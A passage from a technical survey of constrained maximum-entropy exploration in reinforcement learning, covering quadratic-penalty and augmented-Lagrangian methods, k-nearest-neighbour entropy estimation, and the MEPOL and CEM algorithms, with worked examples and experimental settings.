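PGP maximizes state-action entropy rather than state entropy. In this building, the change doubles all the entropies and Lagrange multipliers, so $\beta$ must also double to give the same excess.

Leaving out the square would remove the excess, because with a penalty of $\beta$ times the excess, any $\beta$ above $\ln 3$ makes the constrained optimum the exact solution of the penalized problem. But the slope of this penalty jumps at the budget, so gradient steps of a fixed length keep crossing the budget in both directions. Wolf and colleagues use the square because their proof needs a slope that changes gradually. They recommend the version without the square for problems that are already non-smooth.

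Sampling noise also affects the weight that the penalty puts on cost. Suppose a policy meets the budget exactly, and the estimated excess is equally likely to be $+0.05$ or $-0.05$. With $\beta=10$, the weight is 1 in half of the batches and 0 in the other half, so it averages 0.5 when it should be 0. In this example the error makes the policy more cautious. The method estimates both the weight and the gradient from the same episodes, so their errors can be correlated. Wolf and colleagues prove that the resulting bias shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the batch size, so they don't collect separate samples for the two.

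### The guarantee for the last policy

The first of the proof's two parts shows that PGP solves the penalized problem. The squared excess is convex in $d$, so the penalized objective is concave in $d$ and the hidden-convexity argument of the primal-dual proof applies. Unlike in the primal-dual method, no multiplier changes the objective during training, so each step shrinks the remaining gap by a fixed fraction, apart from a small error, and the bound holds for the latest policy instead of an average. For large $\beta$, reaching a gap of $\delta$ takes a number of iterations proportional to $\beta/\delta$, with a batch size proportional to $\beta^2/\delta^2$.

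The second part turns this into separate bounds on entropy and cost, and it needs strong duality. This means that a finite multiplier $\mu$ exists for which no policy can gain more than $\mu$ nats per unit of excess:

$$H(d)\le H(d^*)+\mu v,\qquad v=\big[\langle c,d\rangle-b\big]_+.$$

If the penalized value $H(d)-\beta v^2$ is at most $\delta$ below $H(d^*)$, then $\beta v^2\le\mu v+\delta$, and solving for $v$ gives

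$$v\le\frac{\mu+\sqrt{\mu^2+4\beta\delta}}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ of order $1/\varepsilon$ and $\delta=1/\beta$, the violation and the entropy's difference from the constrained optimum are both at most of order $\varepsilon$. Reaching this accuracy takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations with $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes each, or $1/\varepsilon^6$ episodes in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with 16 times for the variance-reduced primal-dual method, whose guarantee covers only averages.

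Without strong duality, the first part still bounds the violation, because entropy has a maximum. But the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt\beta$, so halving it requires quadrupling the penalty coefficient instead of doubling it.

The theorem bounds the expected positive excess of the final policy, so training runs that end under budget do not offset runs that end over it. A single run can still end far over budget, but the probability that it exceeds the budget by more than $10\varepsilon$ is at most 10%.

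Wolf and colleagues also give a formula for $\beta$, which is about $6.1/\varepsilon$ in the four rooms. For a violation of 0.01 it gives $\beta\approx606$, although $\beta=50$ would be enough if training solved the penalized problem exactly. The formula also requires $\mu$, which is unknown, or an upper bound on it.

The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions. Like the primal-dual proof, it requires either smoothing the entropy or keeping the visitation shares away from zero. With smoothing, the bound on the number of episodes grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. Wolf and colleagues also run PGP on two continuous tasks, where a fitted density model replaces the counts and the theorem does not apply.

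The rate of $1/\varepsilon^6$ also leaves out a factor of about $1/\varepsilon^8$ that arises when the best policy must never take some actions. A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, so its scores need a wider range as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the proof, the bound on the slope of the inverse map, from occupancy measures back to scores, then grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the number of episodes depends on the fourth power of that bound. The extra factor does not arise in the four-room problem with $b=0.1$, because the best policy there uses every action.

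### Feasibility and the zero budget

The zero-budget case in the four rooms showed that, contrary to what Wolf and colleagues say, a feasible policy does not guarantee strong duality for plain entropy under a linear limit. The general theorem for linear limits also requires a feasible point in the relative interior of the objective's domain, which here means a feasible policy that gives every room a positive share. At $b=0$, no such policy exists because no policy within budget enters room 4.

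PGP would still approach the right solution in this case, but more slowly. If it solved the penalized problem exactly, the share of room 4 would be 0.073 at $\beta=10$, 0.015 at $\beta=100$ and 0.0025 at $\beta=1{,}000$. The corresponding multiplier keeps rising, from 1.5 to 3.1 to 4.9, instead of levelling off at $\ln 3$. Reducing the violation to 0.001 requires $\beta\approx2{,}900$, compared with about 540 when the budget is 0.10. A coefficient proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is therefore too small by a logarithmic factor.

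Wolf and colleagues prove a guarantee for smoothed entropy, but as written it does not cover this case because it uses the multiplier of the unsmoothed problem. The smoothed problem has its own finite multiplier, which grows only logarithmically as the smoothing parameter shrinks. Using that multiplier instead should repair the guarantee with little downside.

### The grid-world test

Wolf and colleagues test PGP on FrozenLake, a grid with four holes in the middle. A step in a hole costs 50, any other step costs $-0.001$, and the expected total must not exceed 0. The agent may therefore spend at most about 1 step in 50,000 in a hole. A policy that never enters a hole has an expected total slightly below 0, so Slater's condition holds.

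They compare PGP with the primal-dual method of Ying and colleagues. To tune it, they searched over seven values each for the policy step size, the multiplier step size and the variance-reduction weight, as well as three batch sizes. The best setting did not use variance reduction. Both methods then trained with eight episodes per batch and ten random seeds. Wolf and colleagues checked the policy in each of the last 1,000 epochs, which makes 10,000 checkpoints per method:

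| Method | Violation at most 0.1 | Violation at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| PGP | 97.21% | 92.43% |
| Tuned primal-dual | 65.33% | 51.01% |

The primal-dual policies oscillated around the limit, so stopping at a random moment would have given a policy outside the stricter tolerance about half the time. PGP's entropy ended slightly below that of unconstrained exploration.

The difference is large, but two details weaken the comparison. Neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are similar, so the evidence is closer to ten independent results than to 10,000. The best multiplier step for the primal-dual method, 0.001, was the smallest value in the search, so a smaller step might have reduced the oscillation further.

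A larger $\beta$ reduced the violation and hardly changed the final entropy, but it slowed training:

| $\beta$ | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs to converge | 2,200 | 2,800 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

Raising $\beta$ by a factor of 20,000 made training only about 4.5 times as long, whereas the theoretical bound grows at least in proportion to $\beta$. An operator who is unsure which value to use can therefore err on the high side. There was also no sign in the tests that batch size needs to grow as $1/\varepsilon^4$, although larger batches helped when the step size was larger.

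It is surprising that such small coefficients work. The PGP policy that Wolf and colleagues show for this comparison used $\beta=0.005$. At that value, a violation of 0.01 lowers a hole's pseudo-reward by only $2\times0.005\times0.01\times50=0.005$ nats. This is far less than the entropy bonus for a cell that the agent almost never visits, so the exact solution of the penalized problem should spend more time in the holes. The likely explanation is sampling, because a hole that none of the eight episodes enters contributes nothing to the gradient, however high its pseudo-reward. The test is therefore good evidence that PGP is stable in practice but weaker evidence for the theory behind it.

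The right $\beta$ also depends on the units of cost. In a second test, Wolf and colleagues lowered the cost of a hole from 50 to 2 and needed larger coefficients, so they raised them by a factor of about 25. By the formula $\mu/(2\beta)$, this keeps the violation the same in units of cost. To keep the time spent in holes the same, they would have to raise the coefficients by a factor of 625, because the penalty squares the cost. A third test replaced the cost limit with a maximum distance from a reference path's occupancy measure. The entropy rose as they loosened this limit, which shows that PGP can also handle nonlinear constraints.

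### Combining a penalty with a multiplier

The augmented Lagrangian method uses a multiplier to remove the violation that a quadratic penalty leaves behind. In the notation used here, each round solves

$$\max_\theta\ H(d_\theta)-\beta\Big[\langle c,d_\theta\rangle-b+\frac{\mu}{2\beta}\Big]_+^2$$

and then adds $2\beta$ times the remaining excess to $\mu$, without letting it fall below zero. The term $\mu/(2\beta)$ acts like a tighter budget, and the updates find out how much tighter it has to be.

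In the four rooms, with $\beta=10$ and $\mu$ initialized to 0, the excess after each of the first five rounds is 0.037, 0.012, 0.004, 0.0014 and 0.0005. A penalty alone would need $\beta\approx1{,}000$ to match the fifth-round excess. The penalty also damps the oscillation. With a step size of 25, the plain multiplier update does not converge, but an augmented Lagrangian with $\beta=12.5$ removes about 70% of the remaining error per round.

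Lu and colleagues prove a last-iterate guarantee for this method in ordinary constrained MDPs. The method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, provided that the policy in round $t$ solves that round's problem to an accuracy of order $1/t^2$. Across all rounds, it needs about $1/\varepsilon^6$ gradient evaluations, both for policies stored as tables and for softmax policies whose scores are linear in known features. PGP's bound has the same exponent but counts sampled episodes, and a single gradient evaluation may need many of those.

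In a small grid world, the penalty method's final policy converged smoothly, while a primal-dual method oscillated. On larger simulated control tasks, the penalty method performed about as well as established safe-learning algorithms. The proof covers only linear rewards. Its outer part relies on concavity in the occupancy measure, so that part may extend to entropy, but the inner solver would need a new proof.

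Müller and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian to limit violations during learning. Over $K$ episodes, their algorithm keeps the sum of all positive violations to about $\sqrt K$. At most about $\sqrt K/\varepsilon$ episodes can then exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is 10,000 out of a million episodes for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The bound allows these episodes to occur at any point in training, so the last policy could also exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more.

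The algorithm needs a policy known to stay strictly within the limit, which it runs first to collect data. The proof covers small problems with a fixed horizon and linear costs. Computation is also an obstacle, because with the step sizes in the proof, the bound on the number of planning problems in episode $k$ grows as $k^5$.

### Damping the multiplier

Ding and colleagues keep the primal-dual updates but add two terms to the Lagrangian, $\tau$ times the policy entropy and $\tau\mu^2/2$. The second term pulls the multiplier towards zero at every update, which damps the oscillation. For a given policy, the multiplier that minimizes the Lagrangian is the excess $v$ divided by $\tau$. Substituting it turns the multiplier terms into a penalty of $v^2/(2\tau)$, so apart from the policy-entropy term, the regularized problem has the same solution as a quadratic penalty with $\beta=1/(2\tau)$.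 In the four rooms, $\tau=0.05$ corresponds to $\beta=10$ and would leave the same excess of 0.037.

Ding and colleagues prove that the policies converge to this regularized solution, and that a suitably small $\tau$ brings the last policy close to the true optimum. Their second method drops the extra terms and uses optimistic gradients, which extrapolate from recent gradients to the next step to reduce overshooting. Its error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, but that factor depends on the problem and can be close to 1. If the constraint is tightened slightly, either method can produce a last policy that satisfies the original one.

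Both results require Slater's condition and a linear objective. The policy entropy in the first method only stabilizes training, so that method's guarantee does not cover how evenly the robot visits the rooms.

### Approaching the budget from inside

Milosevic and Scherf's approach is meant to keep every policy within budget during training. It starts from mirror descent, where each update maximizes the current pseudo-reward minus a term for how far the new occupancy measure is from the current one. They show that common deep reinforcement learning algorithms approximate this update, so these algorithms can maximize entropy with little change.

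To include the budget, they add a barrier such as $-\ln(b-\langle c,d\rangle)$ to the function that defines distance. Distances then grow without limit near the budget, so steps towards it become ever shorter. The barrier is supposed to stop the policy from crossing the budget, whereas a quadratic penalty lets it cross and then pushes it back. The barrier changes only the distance, not the objective, so it does not move the optimum.

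The method needs a starting policy that is strictly within budget, so it cannot be used with a budget of zero in the four rooms. The convergence result that Milosevic and Scherf cite applies to gradient flows, which move continuously. A training algorithm takes finite steps using estimated costs, so it can still cross the barrier.

Milosevic and Scherf's framework covers entropy and other nonlinear objectives. One of their tests maximizes state-action entropy under a constraint in a problem with only two states and two actions, where their method learned from fewer samples than an ordinary Lagrangian policy gradient. A second test, on a 5 by 5 grid, trained two policies to behave differently from each other while staying close to a given policy, and the method came close to the best solution. Each update requires a matrix of second derivatives, which can be computed for problems this small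 but is much harder to compute for a large network. They leave convergence guarantees for parameterized policies to future work.

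## Estimating entropy in continuous state spaces

Most of the algorithms so far count visits to estimate how a policy divides its time among states. A robot's position, speed and joint angles are continuous, so it almost never returns to exactly the same combination. After 10,000 steps, its table of visits has 10,000 entries with one visit each. The entropy of that table is $\ln 10{,}000$ whether the robot crossed the building or made small movements in one corner.

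The gradient formula has a related problem. Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that a finite vector cannot represent a continuous occupancy measure, so the derivative with respect to its entries is no longer well defined.

### Why a finer grid does not help

Dividing the space into cells makes counting possible again, but only when the space has few dimensions. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *SUN* with a simulated lunar lander that has six continuous coordinates and two binary ones. With 50 intervals per continuous coordinate, the grid has about 16 billion cells, and nearly every occupied cell holds a single sample. The entropy then depends only on the number of occupied cells.

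Entropy estimated on a coarse grid doesn't reflect how samples are spread within each cell. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of samples that fill the same nine cells equally, one tightly clustered within each cell and the other spread out. Both have a grid entropy of $\ln 9\approx2.20$ nats. An estimate based on distances between samples gives $-10.65$ nats for the clustered set and $-7.43$ for the spread-out set.

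### Differential entropy

For a continuous state, $d(s)$ is a density, such as the share of time per square metre. Differential entropy replaces the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral:

$$H(d)=-\int d(s)\ln d(s)\,ds.$$

If a robot spreads its time evenly over a corridor of length $L$, its position has density $1/L$ and entropy $\ln L$. The entropy is 2.30 nats for 10 metres, 0 for one metre and $-0.69$ for half a metre. Negative values are therefore normal, and zero has no special meaning.

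The value also depends on the units. Suppose each of the four rooms measures 5 by 5 metres and the robot covers each room evenly. The constrained optimum, with shares of $(0.3,0.3,0.3,0.1)$, then has an entropy of $1.314+\ln25\approx4.53$ nats. In centimetres it is 13.74 nats, because each of the two coordinates adds $\ln100$. Doubling the scale of every coordinate in a 36-dimensional state adds $36\ln2\approx25$ nats with no change in behaviour.

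A change of units shifts the entropy of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies or the multiplier $\mu$. But it means that entropy figures from different experiments can be compared only if their coordinates and units match.

Nonlinear changes are more serious because they alter which behaviour counts as even. A robot that spreads its time evenly over speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second spends half its time below 1 metre per second. If it spreads its time evenly over the corresponding kinetic energies, it spends only a quarter of its time below that speed.

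### Estimating density from the nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbor (k-NN) estimator avoids both grids and density models. Take $N$ sampled states with $p$ coordinates each. Around each sample $s_i$, draw the smallest ball that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour. If the ball has radius $R_i$, its volume is

$$V_i=\frac{\pi^{p/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)}\,R_i^{\,p},$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14 and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The ball contains a share of about $k/N$ of the samples, so the density at $s_i$ is roughly $k/(NV_i)$. Averaging the negative logarithm of this density over all samples gives an estimate of the entropy.

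That average is slightly too low. As Young and Dunson (2019), in *Consistent Entropy Estimation for Stationary Time Series*, explain, the true share of time inside the ball varies from sample to sample. For large $N$, the logarithm of $N$ times this share averages $\psi(k)$, the digamma function, which is smaller than $\ln k$. The corrected estimator is

$$\hat H_k=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ln\frac{k}{NV_i}+\ln k-\psi(k).$$

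The correction is 0.577 nats for $k=1$, 0.130 for $k=4$ and 0.010 for $k=50$.

Suppose five samples from a 10-metre corridor lie at the positions below, and $k=1$. In one dimension, the ball is an interval of length $2R_i$.

| Position (m) | Distance to nearest neighbour (m) | Interval length (m) | Estimated density (per m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
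| 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 8.0 | 3.5 | 7 | 0.03 |

The average negative logarithm is 2.00, and the correction raises it to 2.58 nats. A uniform distribution over the corridor has an entropy of 2.30 nats. Squeezing the same five points into a tenth of the space lowers the estimate by $\ln10$, to 0.27. Using $k=2$ on the original points gives 2.96, so the choice of $k$ strongly affects the estimate in a sample this small.

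### Scoring a new policy on old samples

To improve a policy, an algorithm has to know how the entropy would change if the policy changed. Running every candidate policy would be expensive, so the importance-weighted version of the estimator reuses samples from the current policy $\theta_0$ to score a new policy $\theta$. Each sampled state $s_j$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\prod_{z=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_z|s_z)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(a_z|s_z)},$$

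where the product runs over the steps that led to that state. This ratio shows how much more likely the new policy is to follow the same path. The transition probabilities cancel, so the algorithm does not need them. After rescaling, the weights $w_j$ add up to 1.

Let $W_i$ be the sum of the weights of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $s_i$. It estimates the share of time that the new policy spends in the ball, so it replaces $k/N$:

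$$\hat H_k(\theta|\theta_0)=-\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{W_i}{k}\ln\frac{W_i}{V_i}+\ln k-\psi(k).$$

When the two policies are equal, every weight is $1/N$ and the formula reduces to the ordinary estimator.

These products can grow quickly as the policies diverge, as can the weights in the variance-reduced primal-dual method. If the new policy is 2% more likely to take each action on a path of 500 steps, the product is about 20,000. A few samples can then hold almost all the weight in the estimate. The old samples also contain no information about states that the old policy never reached.

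Mutti and colleagues prove that the weighted estimator's bias vanishes as the number of samples grows, and they derive a formula showing that its variance increases with the variance of the weights. The formula omits the covariances between the estimator's terms, so its exact values are unreliable, but uneven weights still make the estimate noisier. An algorithm that uses this estimator therefore needs a trust region, which limits how far the policy may move before the algorithm collects new samples.

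### MEPOL

MEPOL (Maximum Entropy POLicy optimization), the algorithm of Mutti and colleagues, climbs this estimate by gradient ascent. Its inputs are the horizon $T$, the number of samples $N$, the number of neighbours $k$, a step size and the trust-region limit $\delta$. Each epoch has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for $N/T$ episodes of $T$ steps and pool all the visited states.
2. Find the $k$ nearest neighbours of every state and compute the volumes $V_i$, which stay fixed for the rest of the epoch.
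3. Compute the weights and take a gradient step on $\hat H_k(\theta|\theta_0)$.
4. Repeat step 3 until the new state distribution is too far from the old one, then discard the samples and start again.

The distance in step 4 is $\frac1N\sum_i\ln\frac{k/N}{W_i}$, an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two state distributions. MEPOL outputs a single neural network policy, so it does not need to store a mixture.

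By the chain rule, the gradient in step 3 is

$$\nabla_\theta\hat H_k=-\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\nabla_\theta W_i}{k}\Big(1+\ln\frac{W_i}{V_i}\Big).$$

The term $-\ln(W_i/V_i)$ estimates the negative log density, so it serves as the pseudo-reward. The gradient increases the probability of actions that led to isolated states.

The theorem in the MEPOL paper has $V_i$ in place of the 1 because of a differentiation error, whose effect depends on the units. In 24 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.5 has negligible volume, but a ball of radius 2 has a volume of about 32,000, so the extra term would dominate and push the policy away from sparsely visited states. Code that computes the gradient by automatic differentiation avoids the error.

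For their main experiments, Mutti and colleagues list a trust-region limit of 15 nats, compared with 0.05 in some additional tests. At 15 nats, the new policy's share of time near a typical sample could fall by a factor of 3 million, so the limit hardly restricts the update. The cap of 30 gradient steps per epoch and the small step size probably limited the updates instead.

In the tests, MEPOL reached higher entropy than the Frank-Wolfe method of Hazan and colleagues. Because MEPOL maximizes the k-NN estimate directly, Mutti and colleagues also measured entropy on a two-dimensional grid. For the Ant robot, MEPOL scored 3.67 nats, the Frank-Wolfe mixture 1.92 and a random policy 1.86, which is equivalent to visiting about 39, 7 and 6 cells equally often. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they drew a new policy from the mixture at every step instead of every episode, although they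 report that drawing one per episode did worse. The grid result is still good evidence that MEPOL spreads the robot over the floor and does not merely exploit errors in its own estimator.

CEM uses the same weighted estimator and adds a cost limit.

### Fitting a density instead

The main alternative is to fit a density model by maximum likelihood, which Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, combine with policy gradients. They choose a family of densities $q_\omega$ with $m$ parameters, such as a mixture of Gaussians whose means and covariances come from a neural network. The algorithm fits the model to $n$ states sampled from the current policy by maximizing

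$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln q_\omega(s_i).$$

Multiplying the fitted density by the known action probabilities gives an estimate of $d(s,a)$. The policy gradient step then works as it does with counts. Wolf and colleagues also use maximum likelihood to fit PGP's density model for continuous tasks.

The number of samples needed for the guarantee depends on the size of the model rather than the number of states. For a total error of $\varepsilon$ in the estimated shares, it is proportional to $m/\varepsilon^2$. The constants are large, so with $m = 1{,}000$ parameters and an error of 0.1, the bound is 43 million samples times a logarithmic factor.

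The proof assumes that the model family contains the true density and that the samples are independent. Independent samples are hard to collect because each state would require a separate run.

As with visit counts, a small error in a small share can cause a large error in the pseudo-reward. Barakat and colleagues rule out such cases by making the same assumption about the objective's slope as Ying and colleagues, so their guarantee does not cover plain entropy either.

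A poor fit inflates the entropy estimate as well. On fresh samples, the average of $-\ln q_\omega(s)$ equals the true entropy plus the divergence between the true density and the model. A policy can therefore raise its score by visiting states that the model fits badly.

Barakat and colleagues tested learning from demonstrations, not entropy maximization. In grid worlds with 100 to 10,000 joint states, counting worked relatively well on the smallest problem, but the fitted model did much better on the larger ones.

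Mutti and colleagues compare data needs more directly. For the Humanoid robot, MEPOL estimated entropy from 10,000 samples per epoch. The Frank-Wolfe method used a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of density on every sample. They gave this method a million samples because they could not get reliable densities from shorter runs.

Newer density models may narrow this gap. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms a simple density into a complicated one through invertible steps. The paper argues against k-NN because comparing all pairs of samples requires computation that grows quadratically with the number of samples. MEPOL avoids most of that computation with a search tree, but such trees lose their advantage as the number of dimensions grows.

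### Choosing the coordinates

Variation in any coordinate increases entropy, even if the robot stays in the same place. Suppose a robot has two position coordinates and 34 others, such as joint angles, and all of them vary independently. Covering a building of 100 square metres instead of a 4-square-metre corner adds $\ln25\approx3.22$ nats. Varying each of the other 34 coordinates over a 10% wider range adds $34\ln1.1\approx3.24$ nats. A robot that stays in the corner and moves its joints more can therefore score slightly higher than one that explores the building.

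For this reason, researchers often measure entropy over only some of the state variables, although the policy still receives the full state. Mutti and colleagues use 7 of the Ant's 29 variables, which describe its position and orientation, and 24 of the Humanoid's 47. They leave out velocities because these are unstable and spiky, and because making velocities more varied can make positions less varied. In their navigation task, a policy trained to maximize entropy over the Ant's two floor coordinates was a better starting point than one trained to maximize it over all seven variables. Choosing the variables therefore uses knowledge of the later task, even though the method has no reward.

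The units of the coordinates also affect the estimate, because the estimator uses Euclidean distance. Multiplying only one coordinate by 100 shifts the true entropy equally for all policies, but it changes which samples are nearest neighbours. In a finite sample, differences in the other coordinates then have little effect on the distances. Normalizing the coordinates reduces this problem, as long as the scale stays fixed during training.

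Some coordinates do not have a density. The Ant's orientation is four numbers whose squares add up to 1, so the Ant's seven coordinates vary in only six dimensions. The differential entropy is then minus infinity, and the k-NN estimate falls by about 0.38 nats for every tenfold increase in the number of samples. Policies can still be compared if each has the same number of samples. For the binary coordinates of the lunar lander, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues split the samples into groups and add the entropy of the groups to the average estimate within them.

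With camera images, Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of how different two states are, so researchers measure distances between learned features instead. Pratticò and colleagues note that the objective then promotes even coverage of the feature space rather than the original state space. If the features change during training, so does the objective, and doubling every feature raises the entropy even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) therefore uses a fixed feature extractor, which keeps the distance between any two states constant throughout training.

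Practical versions also simplify the formula. *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards a generalized form of entropy, sets the dimension to 1 in the reward and adds a constant inside the logarithm. The constant keeps the logarithm from reaching minus infinity when a robot stands still and several samples coincide. Setting the dimension to 1 in the k-NN entropy estimate would divide its variable part by the true dimension $p$. This doesn't change the best policy when there is no cost limit, but when there is one, the correct multiplier shrinks by the same factor. In the four rooms, measured by floor position ($p = 2$), it would fall from 1.10 to 0.55.

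### Correlated samples, the choice of k and high dimension

The standard theory assumes independent samples, but consecutive states in an episode are close together. Suppose a robot moves only 2 centimetres per step and, averaged over many episodes, covers a hall of 100 square metres evenly, which gives an entropy of 4.61 nats. In a batch of 20 episodes of 500 steps, the four nearest neighbours of a state are mostly the two states before it and the two after it, so the estimate with $k=4$ is only about 2.6 nats. This estimate mainly measures the robot's speed, and a faster robot would score higher even if it covered the hall no better.

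Yang and Spaan acknowledge the correlation and report satisfactory behaviour when $k$ and the number of episodes are large enough. MEPOL used $k=4$ in four of its five main environments, which made it more prone to this error. Ignoring neighbours from the same episode would reduce the error.

Young and Dunson prove that the bias still disappears for correlated samples if the correlation fades quickly enough, and it must fade faster in higher dimensions. Their bound on the bias shrinks no faster than $N^{-1/(p+1)}$ for $N$ samples in $p$ dimensions. Halving the bound therefore takes at least 8 times as many samples in two dimensions and 256 times as many in seven.

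A larger $k$ averages over more neighbours, which makes the estimate more stable but blurs local detail. *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) describes this as lower variance but higher bias. Mutti and colleagues found that $k$ made little difference to MEPOL on MountainCar, but that problem has only two dimensions.

In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away. If 10,000 samples fill a 24-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball large enough to hold four of them has a radius of about 0.94. The estimator assumes that the density is constant inside this ball, which reaches across almost the full range of every coordinate. The Humanoid test used the same number of samples and dimensions, so its entropy values are hard to interpret. MEPOL's entropy was again higher than a random policy's when measured on the two-dimensional grid,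 at 1.92 nats against 0.84.

Recent tests support this concern. *Nonparametric Estimation of Joint Entropy via Partitioned Sample-Spacing* (Ho, Park and Oh, 2025) compares entropy estimators on a range of known distributions, including some with 10 to 40 dimensions. The paper's own method, which uses the gaps between sorted coordinates within cells, had consistently lower errors than k-NN and was about as accurate as normalizing flows, without training. But it still divides the space into cells. Splitting each of 24 coordinates in two would produce about 17 million cells, and the method skips any cell with fewer than two samples. The tests also use fixed distributions, whereas an exploring agent's state distribution would change during training.

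Two studies found that k-NN estimates of divergence become less reliable in higher dimensions. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026), an estimator with $k=\sqrt N$ was reliable for four-dimensional Gaussians with at least 5,000 samples, but all the k-NN estimators became less stable as the dimension rose. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) found that estimates on a set of binary images were reliable between 6 and 15 dimensions but had a growing downward bias above that. These estimators compare two sets of samples, whereas MEPOL reweights a single set, so the exact ranges may not apply to its trust region.

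According to *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), estimates of entropy itself can be biased upward or downward, so an operator cannot treat them as lower or upper bounds. The paper recommends reporting $k$, the normalization and an uncertainty interval with every estimate, checking how sensitive the result is to these choices, and often reducing the dimension first.

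## How CEM works

Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM), Yang and Spaan's algorithm, adds a learned multiplier to MEPOL. Like MEPOL, it trains a single policy without a density model.

### The objective

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the average state distribution is

$$d_T(s)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(s_t=s),$$

with densities in place of probabilities when the states are continuous. CEM looks for the policy that solves

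$$\max_\pi\ H(d_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b.$$

Here $b$ is the budget for a whole episode rather than a single step, so a limit of 10% hazardous steps in a 500-step episode corresponds to $b=50$.

Most constrained methods limit the discounted cost. Yang and Spaan limit the undiscounted total because a real resource, such as a battery, limits total use. Suppose an electric car has a 40 kWh battery and drives for 500 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ and constant energy use, the equivalent limit on discounted use would be about 8 kWh. Now suppose the car rolls downhill for 400 steps without using any energy, then climbs for 100 steps at 0.5 kWh per step. The car needs 50 kWh, so the battery would run out on the climb, but the discounted use is only 0.57 kWh, far below the 8 kWh limit.

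With a finite horizon, the designer can also match $T$ to the length of the later task. If that task is unknown, Yang and Spaan suggest tuning $T$ to balance how much the agent covers against how quickly.

This objective uses the entropy of the average state distribution over many episodes, so it can be high even if the robot covers little in each one, as with mixture policies. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a policy optimized for this average can be far from optimal when run for only a few episodes. With an ordinary reward, the many-episode and few-episode objectives agree because expected reward is linear in the state distribution.

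### One training epoch

Each epoch of CEM has four steps:

1. Run the current policy, with parameters $\theta_0$, for a batch of episodes.
2. Compute the average total cost per episode, $\hat C$, and update the multiplier to $\max\{0,\ \mu+\eta(\hat C-b)\}$.
3. Take gradient steps on the policy, reusing the same batch, until the estimated divergence between the old and new state distributions exceeds a limit $\delta$.
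4. Discard the batch and start again with the new policy.

The gradient steps in the third step reduce the loss

$$\ell(\theta)=-\hat H_k(\theta|\theta_0)+\mu\,\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_n|s_n)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(a_n|s_n)}\,A^c(s_n,a_n).$$

The first term is MEPOL's importance-weighted entropy estimate. The second is a surrogate for the change in cost, averaged over all $N$ state-action pairs in the batch. It uses the cost advantage

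$$A^c(s,a)=Q^c(s,a)-V^c(s),$$

where $V^c(s)$ is the expected discounted future cost from state $s$ under the current policy, and $Q^c(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the first action is $a$. Suppose the robot is at the door of the stairwell room, where the current policy has an expected future cost of 2. If going in raises this to 5, the action has an advantage of 3, and making it more likely increases the loss.

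In the four rooms with 500-step episodes, a robot that divides its time evenly spends 125 steps in room 4. With $b=50$ and $\eta=0.01$, the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.75. If the policy steps found the best policy for this multiplier, the robot would spend about 68 steps in room 4. The divergence between the even division and this policy is about 0.05 nats, so a limit of 0.1 would allow the change in a single epoch. The surrogate in this building is 0.99 times the change in room 4's share of time, so the correct multiplier is again close to $\ln3$.

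The conference paper leaves most settings to its appendix. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation with a chapter on CEM, lists them for the five test environments, which range from a point moving in a plane to a simulated car with 56 state variables:

| Environment | Steps $T$ | Budget $b$ | Neighbours $k$ | Divergence limit $\delta$ (nats) | Multiplier step $\eta$ |
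|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | 1,200 | 10 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| MountainCar | 400 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| CartPole | 300 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| PointGoal | 500 | 25 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| CarButton | 500 | 25 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

All five use $\gamma=0.99$, 20 episodes per epoch and at most 30 policy steps per epoch. In MountainCar, the budget allows only ten hazardous steps across the batch, so one bad episode can dominate the estimate of $\hat C$. The divergence limits are much tighter than the 15 nats in MEPOL's main experiments. At 0.1 nats, the policy's share of time near a typical sample falls by about 10%.

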